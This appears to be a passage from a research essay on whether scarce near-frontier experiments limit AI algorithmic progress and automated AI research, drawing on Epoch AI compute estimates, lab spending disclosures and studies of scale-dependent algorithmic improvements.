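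If 10²⁸ FLOP were instead the compute needed with the methods of 2026, the requirement would fall as methods improved, and the frontier would reach it sooner. That would take about a year at Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain from better methods each year, and just under two years at the low end of its range, a twofold gain. The timing is therefore sensitive to how the 10²⁸ threshold is defined. These estimates aren't forecasts of automated research, because nobody has established that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough under either definition.

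Small experiments become more relevant when the eventual training run needs less compute. If better methods cut that run from 10²⁸ to 10²⁷ FLOP, an experiment of 10²³ FLOP is four orders of magnitude smaller than the run instead of five, even with no new chips. Near-frontier experiments don't become more relevant in this way, because a laboratory with a better method usually keeps its training runs as large as before and gets a more capable model.

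But a forecast rarely ends with the first automated researcher. Greenblatt says he cares about improvements relevant to that milestone "and beyond". Once developers have built the first such system, the target becomes a more capable one, which may need a larger training run, and so on. Over a long enough forecast, the eventual scale may rise with the compute that laboratories have. The eventual-scale view is therefore clearest when the forecast names one particular system.

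### Whether the two views converge

If the frontier reaches the eventual training scale, an experiment at 1% of the frontier scale is also at 1% of the eventual scale. So it matters how near automated research is, and in 2026 the laboratories began to publish claims about this.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The eWeek article *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the current system as a set of agents that work on bounded tasks in parallel while people decide what needs doing.

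If OpenAI meets its 2028 date for an automated researcher and frontier scale keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, the largest training run by then would be around 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The automated researcher could need no more than that, which is less than ten times the 2026 frontier, so an experiment near today's frontier would also be near the eventual scale. But OpenAI describes a researcher that works under human supervision, while Greenblatt's figure of 10²⁸ FLOP is for a system that matches the best human researchers without their help. A success in 2028 might therefore still fall well short of his target.

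Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects automation to arrive first on smaller models. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he wrote that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept below the frontier. Under the eventual-scale view, this would be important evidence to the extent that the methods the model found also worked in larger runs. Under a strict moving-target view, it would provide little evidence of progress at the frontier until someone repeated it there.

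An independent test suggests that AI agents are less advanced at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

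The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents discarded those hypotheses after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on tables had rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left, and never again tried a fundamentally different one.

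More compute would probably not have made these projects succeed, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. The agents misjudged what a small experiment can establish, and automated researchers would most need to judge this well if compute were scarce. A laboratory that hopes to replace a few large experiments with many small ones has to be able to tell whether a negative result comes from a bad idea or from a test that was too small.

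When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent framework, they saw many of the same failures. This agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and started scaling up a promising one only when little money was left.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The core team also disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model and plans to repeat the experiment with newer models. So the results are evidence about particular systems in mid-2026, and stronger models may already do better.

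Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. Much of it may consist of improving a number that a computer can check. Agents have already beaten expert humans at some tasks of this kind, including speeding up the training of models at GPT-2's level, which is automated algorithmic research at a tiny scale. How much this research contributes to the eventual system depends on whether the improvements carry over to larger scales.

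None of this gives the eventual scale in FLOP. The agents' failures could mean that an automated researcher needs either a larger training run or a kind of training in research judgement that nobody has worked out yet. In the second case, the eventual scale could be close to the present frontier even if automated research is still years away.

Even if the two yardsticks met, the views would differ over what happened next. Suppose a laboratory builds its automated researcher with 10²⁸ FLOP, its hardware stays fixed, and the researcher then finds methods ten times as efficient. The laboratory can now train an equally capable system with 10²⁷ FLOP, and can test changes to it in experiments a tenth of the old size. If it keeps its runs at 10²⁸ FLOP to get a more capable system, as the moving-target view assumes, near-frontier experiments need as much compute as before. The number of useful experiments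 would then depend partly on whether the laboratory would accept a smaller target.

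## Has the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run changed?

A laboratory can run more near-frontier experiments than before only if its total compute has grown faster than the compute used in its largest training run. This follows from Davidson's formula, which divides total compute by the compute used in the largest run. Epoch AI has estimated both, but its estimates of individual laboratories' total compute go back only to the end of 2023.

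### Growth in training runs and in total compute

AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train in 2012. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a billion times as much, or roughly fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute for AI models in general has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. For frontier language models, its *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. All of these rates exceed the 3.5-fold a year in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

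Total compute is harder to estimate because most laboratories don't disclose it. OpenAI is the only one that has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips, a 17-fold increase in two years.

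A training run that grows fivefold a year grows 25-fold in two years. OpenAI could therefore run about a third fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2023, if its own runs followed the general trend. With fourfold annual growth, the number would have risen slightly, and with sixfold growth it would have halved. The final chip count is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. Combining the extremes for growth rate and chip count gives a range from a third as many experiments to a third more, which includes the possibility of no change.

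These figures include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025. If it divided its chips in the same way, its research and development compute grew about threefold in 2025, while its total compute grew more than fourfold. With a fivefold rise in the size of training runs, the number of near-frontier experiments it could run would have fallen by about 40% in one year.

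For the years before 2023, we must rely on a rough comparison of two training runs. One is AlexNet, which its developers trained on two consumer graphics cards in under a week. In a year, those two cards alone could have completed more than 50 such runs, or over 5,000 experiments at 1% of the size.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took far longer. Epoch AI estimates that its training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. At the middle of both ranges, the run used about 8 million chip-days, roughly a tenth of the 80 million or so that OpenAI had that year, allowing for growth in its stock of chips. The full year's compute would have been enough for about 1,000 experiments at 1% of the run's size, or between about 500 and 2,200 across Epoch's ranges.

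So the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run may have fallen about fivefold between 2012 and 2024, while the compute of a frontier run grew by at least eight orders of magnitude. Much of the fall comes from longer training, since a four-month run takes up far more of a laboratory's year than a one-week run on the same chips. This estimate compares a university group with a large company, and the university group may have had other graphics cards. Even so, Davidson's guess that the number fell a little looks about right for a single laboratory.

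### One laboratory and the whole field

The number of near-frontier experiments has fallen faster for the field as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports a later Epoch estimate that peak computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments the field can run falls by 40% to 50% each year.

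OpenAI avoided most of this decline by taking a larger share of the world's chips. It had around 10% to 15% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and less a year earlier. But its share can't keep growing this way for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. They have about 80% within five years. After that, a laboratory's compute can grow only about as fast as the world's, and its number of near-frontier experiments will fall unless its training runs also grow more slowly.

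In an April 2025 Forethought article, Davidson argued that near-frontier experiments can't have been the bottleneck on algorithmic progress, because their number fell over ten years while progress didn't slow. His argument is about the field as a whole, not individual laboratories. He inferred the fall because training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

He gave no figures for the fall, but simple arithmetic confirms it. At 4.4-fold a year, training runs grow about 2.7-million-fold in a decade. Computing per dollar has historically risen about 30% a year, or 14-fold in a decade. Spending on AI hardware would therefore have had to rise about 200,000-fold to keep pace with training runs. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. A 200,000-fold rise to that level would have had to start from about $5 million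 in 2016, but the world was already spending far more than that.

The inference from this decline to Davidson's conclusion is weaker. In 2015 the field had few researchers and may have had enough compute for many more near-frontier experiments than they could plan. If so, the number of possible experiments could fall a long way without slowing research, and still become a limit later. It is also hard to show that progress didn't slow. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the yearly gain from better methods runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so a large slowdown could have gone undetected.

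Another objection, from a commenter on the article, is that each firm can keep its number of experiments constant by spending more. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on training a model and now spends $100 million. If it spends an additional 50% of that amount on experiments each time, it can still run 500 experiments at 0.1% of full size. The commenter granted that the total across the field may have fallen, and that companies now share less about their results. If every company has to repeat its rivals' experiments, the field learns less from the same number of experiments.

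Davidson answered that final runs take up more of a laboratory's compute than they used to. He thought that OpenAI's largest runs in 2015 would have used far less than 10% of its compute and that this was no longer true, though he wasn't confident. OpenAI was only founded in December 2015, so that year isn't much of a test. GPT-4.5 is estimated to have used a tenth of the year's compute, which barely fits his answer because it is right at his threshold. The fall he describes in the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run is also perhaps tenfold, which is small compared with the growth of compute.

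### How laboratories divide their research and development compute

The number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory actually runs depends on how it divides its compute between these experiments, final training runs and other work. Published figures for this split appear to conflict.

According to reports in The Information and The New York Times, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which suggests that experiments took a minor share. Epoch AI instead estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute that year, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs of released models, which suggests that experiments took most of the compute.

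The two can both be right, because they define "research" differently. OpenAI hasn't explained how it separates research from training. If final runs cost $500 million, most of the $3 billion for "training" must have paid for something else, such as trial runs and models that OpenAI never released. The $1 billion for research is also an accounting charge for a cost that OpenAI spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion. If the period were four years, spending would be $4 billion, and the ratio of research to training would be 4:3 instead of 1:3. All these numbers come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

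Denain and Wu made similar estimates for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

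Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what the leaders have learned and skip many experiments. MiniMax's spending fits this expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12%.

Shares of FLOP would differ from these shares of spending, because chips sit idle more often in experiments, when jobs fail and researchers debug them or wait between runs. If final runs used the chips twice as efficiently, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 17% of the FLOP. Some of the rest goes to generating synthetic training data rather than to experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will use 35% of all its compute for experiments, 20% for synthetic data and 20% for training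 runs. If actual budgets are anything like this, Denain and Wu's figures considerably overstate the compute available for experiments.

Financial disclosures from 2026 give larger but less specific figures. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI's accounts show research and development costs of $7.8 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. These figures cover more kinds of spending than Epoch AI's $5 billion, since research and development costs in company accounts normally include salaries.

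Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware calculates from the prospectus that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. A year earlier the figure was $1.2 billion. Anthropic doesn't separate experiments from final runs, and "internal use" includes the work its staff do with Claude, its AI model.

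Spending in this category therefore rose about fivefold in a year, as fast as frontier training runs have grown, so Anthropic may have kept its number of near-frontier experiments steady or increased it. According to a summary by Globaia, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not surprise METR. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The speed-up doesn't show that near-frontier experiments are unimportant, and so doesn't clearly support Davidson, because Anthropic may have been able to afford as many of them as before.

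### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

The calculations so far mostly assume that a laboratory's training runs follow the general trend, but OpenAI's did not in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

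Epoch AI attributes this to a new way to use compute after pretraining. In late 2024, developers learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. With these methods, a model could match one that had about ten times as much pretraining. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the later stages. With the new methods, it could get similar performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on the later stages.

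This explains why OpenAI could use a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that doing so would have taken more experiments than OpenAI had the compute or time to run, and perhaps more training data than it had. Experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were better at coding. All of this is an outside reconstruction, and OpenAI has not published how much compute either run used.

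OpenAI's final training run shrank, but its compute for everything else grew. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The number of near-frontier experiments OpenAI could run therefore rose, if "near-frontier" is measured against the size of its own flagship model. The table compares this with other measures.

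| Whose compute | Compared with | Growth in compute | Growth in training run | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Trend in the largest runs | 17-fold | 25-fold | Down by a third |
| OpenAI, end of 2023 to end of 2025 | Most leading models since GPT-4 | 17-fold | Under threefold | Up more than fivefold |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5 | Over fourfold | Smaller run | Up more than fourfold |
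| World, 2025 | Trend in the largest runs | Threefold | Fivefold | Down by 40% |

The second row uses Epoch AI's observation that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs grew much faster, but they often didn't produce the best models. The periods don't match exactly, and the row is only a rough guide. Still, near-frontier experiments seem to have become more plentiful if the frontier is defined by capability, but scarcer if it is defined by size.

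GPT-5 supports one premise of the moving-target view and counts against another. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI could not simply apply methods that worked on a smaller model at GPT-4.5's size. It needed more experiments on large models first, as the moving-target view predicts. But it dealt with the shortage of those experiments by training a smaller model. Its final run didn't automatically grow with its compute, because OpenAI chose the run's size by weighing what another dollar would achieve in pretraining, later training or experiments. The field's largest run did keep growing, since Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and used more compute than any earlier run that Epoch AI knows of.

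Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. Compute for the later stages of training was growing so fast, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon make up most of the compute in a run. Further growth in those stages would then require more compute for the run as a whole, so Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

This is consistent with the perplexity scores that OpenAI published in November 2026, which measure how badly each model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. But perplexity also falls when developers find better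 methods or data, so we can't infer from the gain how much larger the training runs became. The scores also may not be fully comparable, because after GPT-4 OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces.

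## At what scale were past algorithmic improvements found, and where do they pay off?

Knowing how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run doesn't tell us whether its researchers needed to run them. Past improvements are better evidence of that. For each one, we can ask how much compute researchers used to find it and, separately, how its benefit changes with the size of the training run that uses it. For example, researchers might spend an afternoon on a few chips and find a method that saves little compute in small runs but a great deal in large ones.

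The moving-target view is a claim about how much compute it takes to find improvements, but much of the evidence people offer for it is about how much those improvements help.

### Benefits that grow with the size of the run

Researchers measure the benefit of a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new method needs. An improvement is scale-invariant if this gain is the same at every size of training run, and scale-dependent if the gain changes with size.

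Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions produced this gain.

The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher replaces one component of a modern model with an older version and measures how much more compute the model then needs. The model was tiny, with 3.6 million adjustable numbers. Most of the newer components helped only a little. A newer activation function, the calculation each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate gave less than 5%. The largest gains, nearly twofold each, came from changing how the network keeps its internal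 values in a steady range and from using Adam, a better rule for updating the model.

The gains also overlapped. When the group reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, far less than the 3.43-fold loss predicted by multiplying the separate results. Gundlach and colleagues compare reverting components to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

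Replacing the whole transformer with an LSTM, the type of network it displaced, reduced training efficiency by a factor of 6.28. Even with estimates from other papers for changes the group didn't test, the total gain was less than a factor of 100, far short of 22,000.

The group then trained LSTMs and transformers at a series of increasing sizes and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.28-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 26-fold at the better loss of 4.4, so the benefit of switching to transformers depended strongly on scale. A modern transformer and one built in the style of 2017 improved with scale at nearly the same rate, so the benefit of the small changes between them looked independent of scale.

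The other strongly scale-dependent change corrected a mistake in how developers split compute between model size and training data. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found in the "Chinchilla" paper that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of this change rather than testing it in experiments. The formula gives a gain of only about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP, but about sevenfold at 10²³.

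When extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the gain from switching from LSTMs to Kaplan-style transformers is 846-fold, and the gain from the Chinchilla correction is nearly tenfold. The total gain is 21,400-fold, so everything else together contributes only about 2.5-fold. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to measure each one's share by its logarithm, and the two scale-dependent changes then account for 91% of the total.

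### How far the extrapolation can go

Gundlach and colleagues call 2 × 10²³ FLOP the "2025 compute frontier". Epoch AI explains that this figure comes from a trend line through notable AI models in general, not only the largest. The largest run of 2025 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 2,500 times as much. If the fitted curves held up to that scale, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be about 20 times greater than at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

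There is little reason to trust the curves that far. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the lower figure is an extrapolation over more than five orders of magnitude. The paper's sensitivity analysis starts with a total gain of 3,360-fold for 2023. Varying the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, with losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, gave totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across that range.

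The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

### One switch that looks like steady progress

The fitted curves show how a single scale-dependent change can look like a long series of discoveries. If C is training compute in FLOP, the two losses are

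LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss falls faster with compute for the transformer than for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. The table applies this to a laboratory that switches to transformers at 10¹⁸ FLOP and never changes its method again.

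| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²¹ | 220-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540-fold |
| 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300-fold |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200-fold |

If the laboratory's runs grow 4.2-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for the frontier, it gets from the first row to the last in about six and a half years. Over that time, its efficiency gain over the LSTM doubles every 15 months, which could look like a steady series of discoveries, but its efficiency relative to the first transformer doesn't improve. If the laboratory had kept its runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP, its gain over the LSTM would have stayed at 90-fold.

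This weakens Davidson's argument, which relies on the fact that algorithmic progress didn't slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. Measured progress can continue for years after discoveries stop, as long as training runs keep growing, so the steady rate doesn't rule out a slowdown in discoveries.

### Whether a large benefit needs a large experiment

Researchers may not need large experiments to find an improvement that pays off mainly in large runs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) inferred the need for large experiments from the scale at which improvements paid off in a study he had done with colleagues at the University of Chicago. He wrote that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate", which would make a software intelligence explosion harder to achieve.

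*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides algorithmic improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mostly at large scale. The team used published results to estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and about sevenfold for mixture-of-experts models, and classed both as compute-dependent. They then trained small versions of GPT-2, where three compute-independent improvements together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain over the years.

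Greenblatt replied that the important question is whether researchers can use mostly small experiments to find improvements that work at large scale, even if those improvements don't work equally well at small scale. He noted that researchers first developed the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, the three largest advances Josephson discussed, with about 10¹⁹ FLOP each, or about eight hours on one H100 at 35% of its peak speed. Frontier runs when he replied were about seven orders of magnitude larger. He also guessed that the first signs of each advance came from runs 5 to 100 times smaller than 10¹⁹ FLOP.

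Greenblatt also objected that the only compute-dependent improvement the team tested was multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text. The experiments measured loss, which multi-query attention was never meant to improve. He added that anyone could have predicted the memory savings in large models from first principles, without training one.

Sanderson and colleagues' view of the scale at which improvements are discovered is closer to Greenblatt's than to the one in Josephson's article. They write that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments, and that "compute-dependent" refers to the scale at which the main benefits appear.

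Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also support Greenblatt. Their final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, which predate the H100, yet they showed that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. A series of small runs of different sizes is enough to reveal such a difference, without a frontier run. However, the group knew which designs to compare, and later models had already shown that the transformer's advantage lasts. The experiments therefore don't show how often small runs mislead researchers about less familiar methods.

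Greenblatt conceded that his three examples are unrepresentative. Large advances are probably the easiest to notice, so researchers would tend to find them early, at small scale. The refined versions in current models probably took larger experiments, though he thought it unclear how much the refinements add. He also found it plausible that the methods companies now keep secret are much harder to predict from small runs.

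The Chinchilla correction fits Josephson's account better. At the scales where Kaplan and colleagues worked, their mistake made almost no difference, so small runs gave little reason to suspect it. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction came late because it mattered little until training runs were very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. But later researchers traced the mistake partly to errors of method, such as not counting some of the model's parameters, and more careful work at small scale might have caught those errors.

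Even in this case, the compute needed to see the effect doesn't rise with the frontier, so an experiment big enough to reveal the correction in 2022 would still have been big enough in 2026.

### What the discoveries cost

Josephson also responded to Davidson's suggestion that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He suspected that the experiments researchers call small had grown. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small for a leading laboratory today, but would have been very large a few years ago. If so, the compute used for each discovery should have risen over time.

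*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

| Innovation | Year | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
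| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 2 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ |

Barnett's figure for the transformer is close to Greenblatt's, especially since Barnett's covers every model in the paper. The table also supports Greenblatt's concession about refinements. Grouped-query attention took about 200 times the 10¹⁹ FLOP he gives for its predecessor, multi-query attention, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design took about 10,000 times as much as multi-query attention.

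Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to find. Most of these are ways of splitting a training run across many chips without changing the mathematics, so researchers could check them without training a whole model, but they needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Researchers tested one 2021 method on chips with the combined speed of nearly 500 H100s. These discoveries depend on how large a cluster researchers can use briefly, which counting experiments by FLOP doesn't capture.

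Among the other 27, compute rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and the combined speed of the hardware rose 2.14-fold. Barnett summarizes this as the requirements doubling each year. They grew faster than computation per dollar, so researchers must also have spent more on the experiments.

### A target that moves more slowly than the frontier

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so the compute behind a typical innovation has roughly halved each year relative to those runs. Even at the top of Barnett's interval, the compute behind innovations grows less than fourfold a year, the lowest likely rate for frontier runs.

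Comparing mid-2017 with mid-2024 gives a similar result. On the trend of fivefold growth per year from AlexNet to Grok 4, the largest run in mid-2017 would have used about 10²¹ FLOP, and the transformer paper used 4% of that. By mid-2024 the trend reaches 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The eight innovations that Barnett dates to 2024 used a median of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 0.15% of the trend value. These are totals for whole papers, so the individual experiments were smaller. If an experiment had to use at least 1% of a frontier run's compute to be useful, most of the 2024 innovations would not have been found.

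The compute behind a typical innovation does appear to grow, but much more slowly than the moving-target view requires. If a laboratory's compute grows fivefold a year, it rises about ten-million-fold in ten years. If the compute behind a typical innovation grows 2.53-fold a year, it rises about 11,000-fold in that time, so the laboratory can run about 900 times as many such projects as before. Across Barnett's interval, that figure ranges from about 50 to 20,000. The number of projects would barely increase under the moving-target view, and would rise about ten-million-fold if experiment size stayed fixed.

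But the result changes if "frontier" means a developer's own next run. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if each chip ran at a third of the H100's peak speed. Barnett puts DeepSeek's own tests of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once, at 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5% of that. The share was 0.1% for another innovation in the same model, a method of spreading work evenly among its experts. So some of DeepSeek's research was near its own frontier, as expected under the moving-target view, and some was far below it.

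Barnett measured the compute that researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Innovations that used more compute tended to come from groups with more hardware, so part of the growth may come from researchers using whatever they have. In that case, the compute needed has grown more slowly than 2.53-fold a year.

Other gaps in the data could make the requirement look too low. The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, later papers that confirmed a method at larger scale, and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. If confirming a method takes a growing share of the work, the total requirement per innovation may have risen faster than it appears to in the catalogue. Barnett also excluded work on the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened.

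Barnett, who was interested in regulation, found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight H100s. This overstates the effect of such limits, since researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. But many of the innovations under the limit are older. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take 10²⁴ FLOP, which he estimates is a tenth to a hundredth of a 2025 frontier run.

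### If training runs stopped growing

If algorithmic improvements help more at larger scales, this could slow a software intelligence explosion even if experiments were unlimited. Once training runs stop growing, the methods developers already use stop becoming more valuable, and all further gains have to come from new discoveries. Epoch AI notes that existing models of an explosion omit this effect, so they may count gains from larger runs as the work of researchers.

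Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer. Forethought adds that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much the gains depend on scale, because they counted mixture-of-experts as a twofold gain at every scale. Later studies found that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, but they disagree on its size. One estimated a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and another estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰.

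Byrnes takes a similar view of the past. He credits the field with the transformer, the Chinchilla correction and perhaps another tenfold gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, which is about 30% a year. This is far below the fourfold a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency they lost by adding more chips. This suspicion is hard to assess because Byrnes, by his own account, has never trained a language model, and Amodei knows about results that Anthropic hasn't published.

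More direct evidence that progress can continue at a small scale comes from nanochat, a recent program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. Training the original cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves an efficiency gain of about 100-fold over seven years, or a doubling roughly every year, with no increase in the model's ability. He guesses that the largest part, about eightfold, came from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. In image recognition, Gundlach and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

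These gains came while the frontier was growing, and better-funded research on large models may have contributed to them. For example, synthetic data from a large model can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a small one. Even so, the gains are hard to reconcile with the idea that progress depends entirely on larger runs.

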